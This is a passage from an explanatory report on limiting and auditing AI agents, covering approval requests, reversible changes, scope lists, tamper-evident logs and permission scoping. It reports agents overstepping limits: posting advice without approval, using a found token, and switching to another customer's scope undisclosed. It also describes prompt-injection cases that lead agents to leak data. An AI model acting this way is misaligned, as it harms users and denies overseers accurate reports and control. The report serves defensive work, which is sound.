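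A better starting point for the company is a retrieval record that names the people who can edit each source. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. The label on a result combines the lists from all its inputs. The company could accept a runbook as a source of restart instructions only if everyone on its list was allowed to restart services, which would rule out a page that every contractor can edit.

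Old documents are harder to label. An engineer may have pasted a customer's suggested command into a runbook years ago, and the page's record would name only the engineer. The company could treat every document without a reliable history as untrusted, but the assistant would then refuse to follow many good procedures. Costa and colleagues suggest that a classifier could look for prompt injections and relabel documents that seem clean as trusted. They warn that this could weaken the guarantees, because an attacker's text would also be labeled trusted if it got past the classifier.

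Information can also be wrong even when its source is labeled correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker changes the flight search's own data, AuthGraph will accept the false flight code because it comes from the expected tool. Even without an attacker, a trusted label would not show that version 7 of the billing runbook is out of date.

The model can also make a poor decision using only trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password if there is a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that their agent changed the password after judging a large payment suspicious. It had not read the payment's description, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. The password change broke no policy because the agent had used only trusted amounts and dates.

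## Human approval, reversible actions and read-only deployment

Permission and source checks will always let some bad decisions through, like that password change, so another approach is to limit the damage those decisions can do. The system only gives advice where that is enough, makes changes on its own only if somebody can undo them, and needs a person's approval for the rest.

### Keeping language models out of the control network

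In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, recommended much of this approach for industrial plant. Their guidance on operational technology, written with agencies from five other countries, uses the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The middle column of the table applies these levels to the pump from the start of this report.

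| Purdue level | At the pump | AI the agencies describe there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Vibration sensor, valve | None; the devices supply data |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that opens the valve | Small predictive models |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens for the pump | Predictive models that detect early signs of faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of the site's past readings | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
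| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders and manuals | Language models and agents |

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. By safety they mean preventing physical harm. They reason that a model may invent a plausible reading or answer, and an operator who believes it could damage equipment or run the plant in an unsafe state.

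A language model can still work with plant data if the plant sends the data out of the control network. The agencies prefer this to giving an AI system standing access to that network. In the pump example, the plant's software would copy vibration readings to the business network, and the assistant would read the copy. An attacker who took over the assistant could mislead the technician but would have no connection to the valve.

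When an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest handling them through the plant's existing change-approval process. They are more cautious about systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. If such a system updates control logic, the plant should define when a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

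The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from users and ordinary machines. If the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation. The manual fallback requires staff who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that people lose those skills when they rely on AI. Staff who never practise manual operation may be unable to take over when the AI fails.

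### What a read-only system can still do

When data can only flow out of the plant, an outside system can't operate the valve, but the data is still exposed. The agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage, and that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay valuable for a long time. EchoLeak showed that an assistant can leak confidential material without changing anything.

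Read access can also lead to wider permissions, as it did when the PocketOS agent found a token. An assistant without a shell might be unable to use such a token, but if it repeats the token in a ticket, somebody else could use it.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data. A company therefore has to decide which documents its read-only assistant may open.

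Advice can also do harm when somebody follows it. In 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, although only the engineer was meant to see it. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

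The Information broke the story using internal messages and an incident report, and stressed that the agent had acted without approval. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that no user data was mishandled and that the agent had only answered a question. However, posting the answer was itself an action that nobody had approved.

 Clayton also pointed out that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the incident.

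Both accounts fit the facts. Requiring approval might have kept the answer off the forum, unless the first engineer also found it convincing. But limits on the agent's tools could not have stopped the harmful change, because a person made it. The notice that a bot wrote the answer was evidently not enough to prompt a proper check. Like a request for approval, advice on a consequential change needs to include its sources and the change's likely effects.

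### Making changes reversible

When an assistant can make changes, the company can make them reversible. The software can record how many copies of a service are running before scaling it. It can also delay deletions, as Railway now does for requests through its API. The assistant's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay or erase the saved copy of the data, or the same mistake could remove both the data and the means of recovery.

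A change is reversible in practice only if

time to notice + time to restore < time the old state survives.

Crane noticed his missing database within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. If an agent deleted a volume of records that staff open once a quarter, the same delay would probably end before anyone noticed.

A company has to judge whether a change is reversible by the change's effects as well as by whether the tool has an undo function, because some effects remain after the change is undone. For example, requests can fail during a restart, and closing a valve doesn't recover what has already flowed through it. Even if the company replaces a leaked password, anyone who saw the old one still knows it.

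### Moving from reading to acting in stages

A company can combine these limits by giving an assistant more freedom in stages. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar order for testing AI in industrial plant, starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to realistic systems outside production, and entering production only after sufficient testing. The table suggests what the invented company should know before each stage.

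| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search documents and read metrics | Its credential can't change anything, and someone has reviewed what it can read |
| Proposing | Draft a restart for an engineer to carry out | Its diagnoses of past faults were right, including during outages |
| Reversible change | Restart or scale services, first in staging | Its proposals had good outcomes, calls outside the scope failed in tests, and engineers have rehearsed the undo |

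An assistant can make useful proposals and still be too unreliable to act without approval. Suppose one of 100 pumps is failing, and the assistant flags it and 5% of the healthy ones. About five of its six warnings would be false. A technician could inspect the six pumps and repair the failing one, but an assistant with permission to shut pumps down would also stop the five healthy ones.

If an assistant makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 faultless restarts, the rate could still be about 1%. A company that restarts ten services a week would need 30 weeks to collect that evidence, and a new model could make it obsolete. For rare and irreversible actions, such as deleting a production volume, the company may never collect enough evidence, so a person should still approve them.

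In practice, people often extend autonomy for reasons other than the evidence. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while differences between kinds of work, such as security and documentation, explained only 2.1%. A company that wants autonomy to depend on the evidence has to set the stages of autonomy itself.

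### What an approval request should show

Many approval requests leave out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the action had been approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

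*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the approver can spot the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

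The researchers therefore propose that a request should repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence. Software that records the agent's calls supplies this information, so the approver doesn't depend on the agent's own description. For the billing restart, such a request might contain the following:

| Item | What the engineer sees | What it helps her catch |
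|---|---|---|
| Approved task | Restart billing in staging, once | A call that goes beyond the task |
| Target | Billing | The wrong service |
| Environment | Staging | A restart in production |
| Effect | Requests in progress will fail; the nightly import is running | Bad timing |
| Reversibility | The service comes back; the import may need repeating | Harm that the word "restart" hides |
| Sources | Runbook version 7, superseded by version 9; a customer's comment | Outdated or unsuitable advice |

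When a person approves a restart, the approval should apply only to that exact call. If the assistant later changes the environment or asks for another restart, the software should ask the person again.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's restriction.

| Request shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
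|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with consequences linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Linking the same facts together may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be zero. Linking made no difference to violations that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 with either display. Even with the best request format, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and an engineer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may be much less alert.

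### Whether people catch the dangerous request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Observing how users respond to prompts for harmful commands is a better test.

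Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to review each call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

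The decline over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve. The overall rate is a less certain guide to operations work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer protecting her company's billing service might check more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to support making its automatic check the default.

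Surveys suggest that developers aren't necessarily more careful when the stakes are higher. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than others for six of seven types of action. Developers who knew about past incidents didn't report being more careful either. These are self-reports, and people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. However, the link between knowing about incidents and approving actions remained after the researchers adjusted for use.

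Approvers may not realise that they have missed a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, found that participants were often highly confident while overlooking hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the fault, or misread evidence that revealed it.

### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention is limited, the obvious remedy is to send them fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a control that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious request in the longer stream. Its results come from modelling, but they agree with the decline that Anthropic measured.

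Fewer approval prompts don't always produce more careful decisions, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead.

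The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan's experiment doesn't explain why these participants approved more than the first group. Not every approval was a mistake, since a person may welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. But a company that relies on approval to keep an assistant within its original scope should expect people to widen that scope when the assistant's suggestion sounds helpful.

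A company can reduce approval prompts itself rather than leaving the choice to each user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox confines the actions. The company can also ask users to approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People engage more with plans, although they may reject many over taste rather than safety.

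Software can also refuse clear violations before anyone sees them. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions automatically, a Llama agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 malicious runs, down from 52. It completed 100 legitimate runs, down from 104. In the invented company, software could let the approved restart through, refuse every deletion, and ask the engineer only about the second copy of billing, so that she would have few enough requests to read them.

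Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it found that testers missed most dangerous commands. The automatic check also missed 11% of them. A person who sees only the few remaining requests, with their effects and sources, is more likely to catch some of the commands the check missed than one who has already clicked through 50 prompts.

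### Delay and lost benefit

Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for their fullest approval request, and at that rate 100 approvals would take an engineer 55 minutes. Their volunteers also refused 14.2% of legitimate actions with that request, compared with 8.3% with the short description. During an outage, a wrongly refused restart keeps the service down, and at night an approval may have to wait until someone wakes up.

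Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes. The figure may exaggerate the benefit, because keen users are probably more likely to adopt the feature and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. Still, the difference may help explain why people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained that an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

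## Verifying that actions stayed within the approved scope

An engineer who approves a restart still needs to know whether the assistant restarted that service, once, and changed nothing else. She can't rely on the assistant's report, which can omit things. The company has to compare what changed in its systems with what she approved, using records that the assistant didn't write. Few organisations seem able to do this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments, though they treat such figures as indicative only.

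The procedure has three stages: tests before deployment, a record of every call, and a comparison afterwards.

### Writing the scope as a list

Software can't compare "fix billing in staging" with a log entry, so the company first needs the scope in a form that software can read. For the billing restart, an entry might look like this:

```
approval:     A-1042
approved by:  engineer on call
operation:    restart_service
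service:      billing
environment:  staging
uses:         1
valid:        09:10 to 09:40
not during:   nightly data import
```

Any change that no entry covers is forbidden. The permission review found 16 changes that the assistant's token allowed. This entry covers one of them, so the other 15 should fail, and each becomes a test.

The company should design this list together with its call records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a rule against a log can show that the system complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question undecided. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, it can't be checked, however many events the software logs. The last line of the entry above could easily become such a rule, because a reviewer can't determine whether the restart was allowed unless a record states whether the import was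 running. The company can find these gaps before deployment by naming the field that would settle each line of the list.

### Trying the forbidden operations

An engineer now extends the permission review's direct tests to every operation the list forbids, using the assistant's own credential and the same spare services and empty volumes. Direct requests test whether those operations are possible with that credential. The assistant's refusal to delete a volume wouldn't show that the deletion is impossible, because it might refuse in the test and comply a week later.

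If only the enforcement point holds the credential, the engineer should send each request twice, once through the enforcement point and once from the assistant's machine, bypassing the enforcement point. The policy should block the first attempt, and the second should fail because the assistant has no credential to send.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Restart the spare service in production | Refusal |
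| Delete the empty volume in staging | Refusal |
| Obtain approval for a restart, then change the environment before it runs | Refusal |
| Use one approval for a second restart | Refusal |
| Restart after the engineer has withdrawn her approval | Refusal |
| Restart while the policy file is missing | Refusal |
| Restart billing in staging, as approved | Success |

Without the last row, a system that refused everything would pass.

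Tests like these can find faults that a design review misses. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes four defects that testing revealed in a working enforcement system. In one, the software checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an agent could swap the file after approval. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file before Jing fixed the defect. In another, an agent could reuse an approval, and the software blocked only 77.8% of the attempts until Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

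One of Jing's results shows why every operation needs its own test. The system's sandbox blocked the agent from writing outside its working folder, and Jing's model of the sandbox treated deletions there as blocked too. The sandbox did block them on the same disk volume as the folder, but it allowed a deletion on another volume without warning. The tester should therefore check the target after each request as well as read the reply.

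### Running realistic and hostile scenarios

Next, the assistant itself works through complete tasks in a test environment. Someone has to decide in advance which calls are authorised in each scenario. In one scenario from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes, and the agent tries another query at minute 50. The earlier queries must succeed and the late one must fail. The scenario must also specify what happens to a query that is running when the user withdraws permission. The invented company could test the same thing by having the engineer cancel the restart while the assistant is still reading the runbook.

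For a hostile version, a tester could use a customer's account to add a ticket comment that recommends restarting login. The tests by Millstone and colleagues included 20 hostile tasks in which the attacker adapted to the system's responses. Software used the recorded calls and their effects to decide whether a forbidden change had occurred. Language models judged only what software could not, such as whether an answer was useful, and could not overrule the recorded evidence.

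That division of work makes sense because models are inconsistent judges. Jing asked three models to rule on 150 proposed actions five times each, at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. Repeated rulings on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation. Test tickets should therefore look like real ones, including their spelling mistakes.

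### What a clean test proves

The earlier limit of about 1% after 300 faultless restarts comes from a short calculation, which also applies to test runs. If each of 300 independent runs has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

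At that rate, the company could still expect about 100 bad runs in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester notices every violation. If the 300 runs consisted of ten scenarios repeated 30 times, and the assistant always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the company would have only ten independent results and a bound of 26%. Models vary from run to run, so the bound would be between 1% and 26%. If the tester's check misses a quarter of violations, the bound for 300 independent runs rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

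The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, whereas an attacker can keep rewording their text until it works. Including attacks in the test helps, but the test then covers only those the tester thought of.

If the model or a tool changes, the bound no longer applies and the company has to start counting runs again, because the 300 runs tested a different system. A new model may respond differently to the same ticket, and a new argument on the restart tool allows calls that no test run could have made.

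The results of direct tests don't depend on the model or the attacker's wording. If the service controls block a production restart because the credential lacks that permission, that single result is better evidence than 300 clean runs, as long as nobody changes the credential or the access rules.

### Recording each call

Once the assistant is in use, the enforcement point should write a record for every call.

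| Field | In the billing restart | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The engineer, through the assistant | Whether she had the right to ask |
| Task | Approval A-1042 | Which entry in the scope list applies |
| Tool version | Restart tool, version 3 | Whether anyone had reviewed that version |
| Arguments | Billing, staging | Whether the call matches the entry |
| Policy version | Version 12 | Whether the decision followed the rules in force at the time |
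| Decision | Allowed at 09:14, with the matching rule | Whether the check took place |
| Source identifiers | Passages and tool outputs in the prompt | Which text could have prompted the call |
| Result | Restart completed | Whether the approval is used up |

The source identifiers point to the retrieval record, so the call record doesn't need to repeat the text.

A tool call's arguments can change between the model's proposal and the execution. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore records separately what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result. If the proposal names staging but the command that ran names production, the fault lies in the software between them. It also records who approved the action and exactly what the approver saw.

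Logs need to include refused calls too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or looking for a way around the policy.

The record should also state the scope in force at the time of the call. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes an experiment on a system serving several customers, in which twelve agents used a shell to switch to another customer's scope and then called the tool again. None of them disclosed this in its answer. A log organised by credential would have attributed the calls to whichever customer the credential named. The researchers identified all twelve because their log recorded the scope for each call. The agents could switch scopes because the scope was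 in a plain file they could write to, and a signed token would have prevented this.

Experts disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including the plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and a supplier's contract may forbid storing it. An engineer needs only the call and the approval to determine whether the call was in scope, although the reasoning may help her understand a mistake.

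### A denied call from instruction to record

Surapani and colleagues trace the records of a denied call in their calendar example, where an invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outsider.

| Step | Event | Decision or record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings | Software grants permission to read that week's calendar, and nothing else |
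| 2 | The assistant lists the meetings | Allowed |
| 3 | The invitations enter the prompt | Software labels their text untrusted |
| 4 | The assistant proposes a salary lookup | Refused: outside the scope, and prompted by untrusted text |
| 5 | The assistant proposes an email to the outsider | Refused: no permission to send, and prompted by untrusted text |
| 6 | The enforcement point writes its record | Matching rule, sources, outcome and redacted arguments, linked to the user's session |
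| 7 | The user reviews the refusal | She can confirm it, approve the call once or narrow the scope |

The last step gives the user a way to correct a false denial. It comes after a firm refusal, so nothing happens if she ignores it.

The record's possible contents depend on where the check takes place. A check at the email service can verify the token and the recipient, but it has no information about the invitation, so it couldn't complete step 6. A check inside the assistant's own software can trace the email back to the invitation, but a sub-agent might call the email tool by another route and leave no record. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

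### Comparing the records with the systems' own logs

A call that bypasses the enforcement point leaves no record there, so the company also needs logs from elsewhere, such as the change logs that the service controls and the storage system each keep. Software tries to match each change made under the assistant's identity to a record at the enforcement point, then compares the matched records with the scope list.

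| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Matching record, inside the scope | 1,233 |
| Matching record, outside the scope | 3 |
| No matching record | 4 |
| Total | 1,240 |

Three of the 1,236 changes with a matching record (0.24%) were outside the approved scope and are violations. The enforcement point received and allowed each call, so the policy must have been wider than the approval. An engineer can find the responsible rule in the record, correct that rule, and search for other calls it allowed.

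She should still start with the four unmatched changes, even if all four turn out to be harmless restarts in staging. They show that a change can reach the company's systems by a path that nobody was checking. No rule applied on that path, so the next change could be to any target the credential can reach. The 0.24% rate excludes these changes because it covers only the calls that somebody checked. If all four were also outside the scope, the rate would be seven in 1,240, or 0.56%.

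An unmatched change can appear even when the assistant didn't bypass the check. Someone may have used the assistant's token in a script, the service may have restarted itself under the same identity, or the enforcement point may have lost the record. The engineer investigating can rule these out one at a time. It would be prudent to replace the token in the meantime, so that any copy of it stops working.

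The best way to match records to changes is for the enforcement point to attach a unique number to each request and for the target system to log it. Without that number, the software has to match by operation, target and time, and it must match each record to only one change. Otherwise, a second restart a few seconds after the first would match the same record and go unnoticed.

The company should also compare the records in the other direction. If the enforcement point allowed a call but the target logged no change, the call may have failed, or the target's log may be incomplete. If the enforcement point refused a call but the change happened anyway, the assistant or somebody else made it another way.

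This comparison starts from changes made under the assistant's identity, so it would miss an agent that used somebody else's token, as happened at PocketOS. The company can partly address this by searching the targets' logs for any request from the assistant's machine, whatever credential it used. The comparison also covers only changes, so finding a leak through a read requires a separate comparison with the logs of who opened what. Some traffic may also bypass the enforcement point. For instance, the prototype that Millstone and colleagues tested doesn't cover streamed responses or MCP requests for documents and prompts.

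### How well audits detect violations

Comparing an agent's tool calls with the approved scope is simple when the scope is a written list. Without one, an auditor has to infer the scope from the user's request, and the evidence suggests that this produces many false alarms. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested an audit that infers scope in this way. Before the agent reads any tool output, a model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools, some argument values and the order of steps. Ordinary software then compares each call with the plan in a few microseconds.

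Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs through the audit and counted an attack as stopped if the audit flagged its first malicious call. On that measure, attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the audit also flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks. Most of the protection came from the list of tools, while the rules about order caused the most false alarms.

A milder version dropped the rules about order and ignored calls that only looked up the user's own data. Attack success was 4.3%, and Shavit's abstract pairs this with 8.8% of harmless tasks blocked. The two figures shouldn't be paired, because the 4.3% was calculated as if the software withheld every flagged call, and the audit flagged calls in 27.6% of harmless tasks. The 8.8% includes only the tasks in which a call was blocked outright.

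A second model then reviewed the flagged calls without seeing any tool output. It cleared about a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the more than 200 harmful ones, which reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flag to 21.1%. A company with 1,000 harmless tasks a month would still have to investigate about 211 of them, so people might soon stop reading the flags closely.

Checking calls against a plan works much better than looking for unusual behaviour. When Shavit inserted attacks into otherwise normal sessions, the audit detected 76% of them, compared with 7% to 12% for detectors that learn a user's habits and operate at a 5% false alarm rate. However, the audit's scores did not reveal when another person took over a session and made ordinary requests. Each request matched its own plan, so only a check of the requester's identity could have helped.

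All of Shavit's security figures come from replaying logs of an agent based on a 2024 model. A stopped agent might have found another route, and none of the attackers had adapted to the audit. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the audit, so the trial couldn't show whether the audit helps.

A company can test its audit by planting violations. An engineer could restart a spare service without approval, or remove one record from a copy of the log, and see whether the monthly comparison reports it. *CreepScope* (2026) does this with a research data set. The researchers duplicated some records, altered a saved total and cut off a log just after the step that sent data, and required their checks to fail each time. They also recalculated every total from the individual events, since a saved summary can be wrong even when the events are right.

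### Protecting the records

This verification works only if the assistant can't change the records. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Denying agents write access to logs, as the agencies advise, solves the simplest form of the problem, as long as the enforcement point writes its records to a separate machine.

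Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of log protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit the log without being detected. Users can add entries to an append-only log but can't delete or reorder old ones. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. An outsider can verify the entries in a signed log without trusting the system that produced them.

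Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log could rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They suggest this for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party, and consider storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for an internal audit. In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people.

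A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not ensure that every event reaches the log, and that an attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on. The company therefore needs both the hash chain to detect altered records and the comparison with the target systems to detect missing ones.

Records can also disappear without an attacker. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Making the programs take turns eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. At the two-program rate, the invented company would be missing about 120 of its 1,240 records, and the four changes that bypassed the check would be hard to find among them. Jing's software also skipped damaged lines when reading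 the log, so nobody would have known about them without a separate count.

### Log volume and privacy

The call records are small. The system from Bindschaedler and colleagues adds 512 bytes per event, or about half a gigabyte for a million calls. Prompts and tool outputs take up far more space, and the agencies note that much of it is repetitive and makes useful signals harder to find. The company could keep the short records for years and delete the full text after a few months, as long as it keeps the hashes.

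Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests with simulated incidents, searches by field returned only relevant events. In a plain text search for policy decisions, only 1.3% of the results were relevant, so an investigator would have had to read about 77 entries to find each useful one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests linking each call to its session, its step in the agent's plan and the permission token it used. An investigator could then find every call that used a certain token after the plan changed.

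A detailed log is also a target for theft. Surapani and colleagues warn that it may contain personal data, the full task and details of access tokens. Removing sensitive fields reduces the risk, but it can also make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. For example, if the software redacts the recipient of an email, nobody can later use the log to check whether that recipient was approved.

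Encryption works better for fields that an auditor may need. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The rest stay private only while the company controls what it hands over, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it. For the billing restart, the company could leave the service and environment readable and encrypt the ticket text, which may name customers.

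### Testing again after a change

When a tool changes, it needs new tests and a new approval. The company should also test again after any change of model, prompt, credential or infrastructure. The direct tests are quick and involve no model, so the company can run them after every change and perhaps every night. The scenarios cost more to run, but the company should run the full set for a new model.

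The tests can also stop working. After a change to Jing's software, one method of deliberately breaking it no longer worked. The share of fault tests in which the system refused to act appeared to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system was no less safe than before. Jing noticed because the figure got worse. If a similar defect in a test had made a forbidden request fail for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped service name, the test would have passed every night without checking the permission. The company can guard against this by occasionally giving a test credential the forbidden permission and confirming that the test then fails.

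## Where the approaches disagree: defining the scope in advance and combining permitted actions

Verification checks the assistant's calls against a scope written before the work begins. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate scope that early, and whether checking each call individually limits what the calls do together.

### Whether anyone can write the scope in advance

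Sceptics of defining the scope in advance compare it with writing security policies for ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an analyst can read an app's code to find out why it needs a permission, but an agent has no fixed code to read because it in effect writes a new program for every request. The request often lacks the details a policy needs. In Surapani and colleagues' example, "triage these tickets" states a goal but doesn't specify which changes the agent may make or when its permission ends.

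The agent may find those details in documents as it works, but an attacker may have written the documents. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one safe way to handle a follow-up request, which is to erase the agent's context and derive a new policy from the request alone. The agent then loses everything it has learned, so an engineer halfway through a diagnosis would have to wait while it repeated its log searches.

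The case for deriving scopes automatically is that even a vague request rules out most permissions. A request to "fix billing", for example, gives no reason to delete a volume. Software can therefore start with a narrow scope and ask a person before widening it, as some task-scoped systems do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that users' preferences can supply information the request omits, such as a standing rule about when restarts are allowed.

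### How often derived scopes are wrong

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured errors in permission scoping using 600 invented work requests for a fictional company with six departments. Each request is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs, from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The paper compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, and a simple method based on word frequencies.

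| Method | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |

Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must reach a precision of 0.90 and leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission. No setting met both criteria. A stricter version of RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a needed permission. The most permissive version of Haiku reduced that share to 10%, but its precision fell to 0.697.

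The derived scopes were still far narrower than permissions based on a person's role. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, limiting each department to its standard set removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The second figure overstates the benefit because it also counts removed permissions that tasks needed.

Some of the errors came from how the permissions were defined. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of RoBERTa's risk-weighted excess, and Noyan argues that splitting this permission by data sensitivity would help more than a better classifier.

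Noyan's experiment probably understates the difficulty of operations work. Independent experts who relabelled the requests agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the text of a request must usually have been enough to determine the permissions it needed. A request to find out why billing is failing is harder to label, because nobody knows yet what the repair will involve.

### The gym booking

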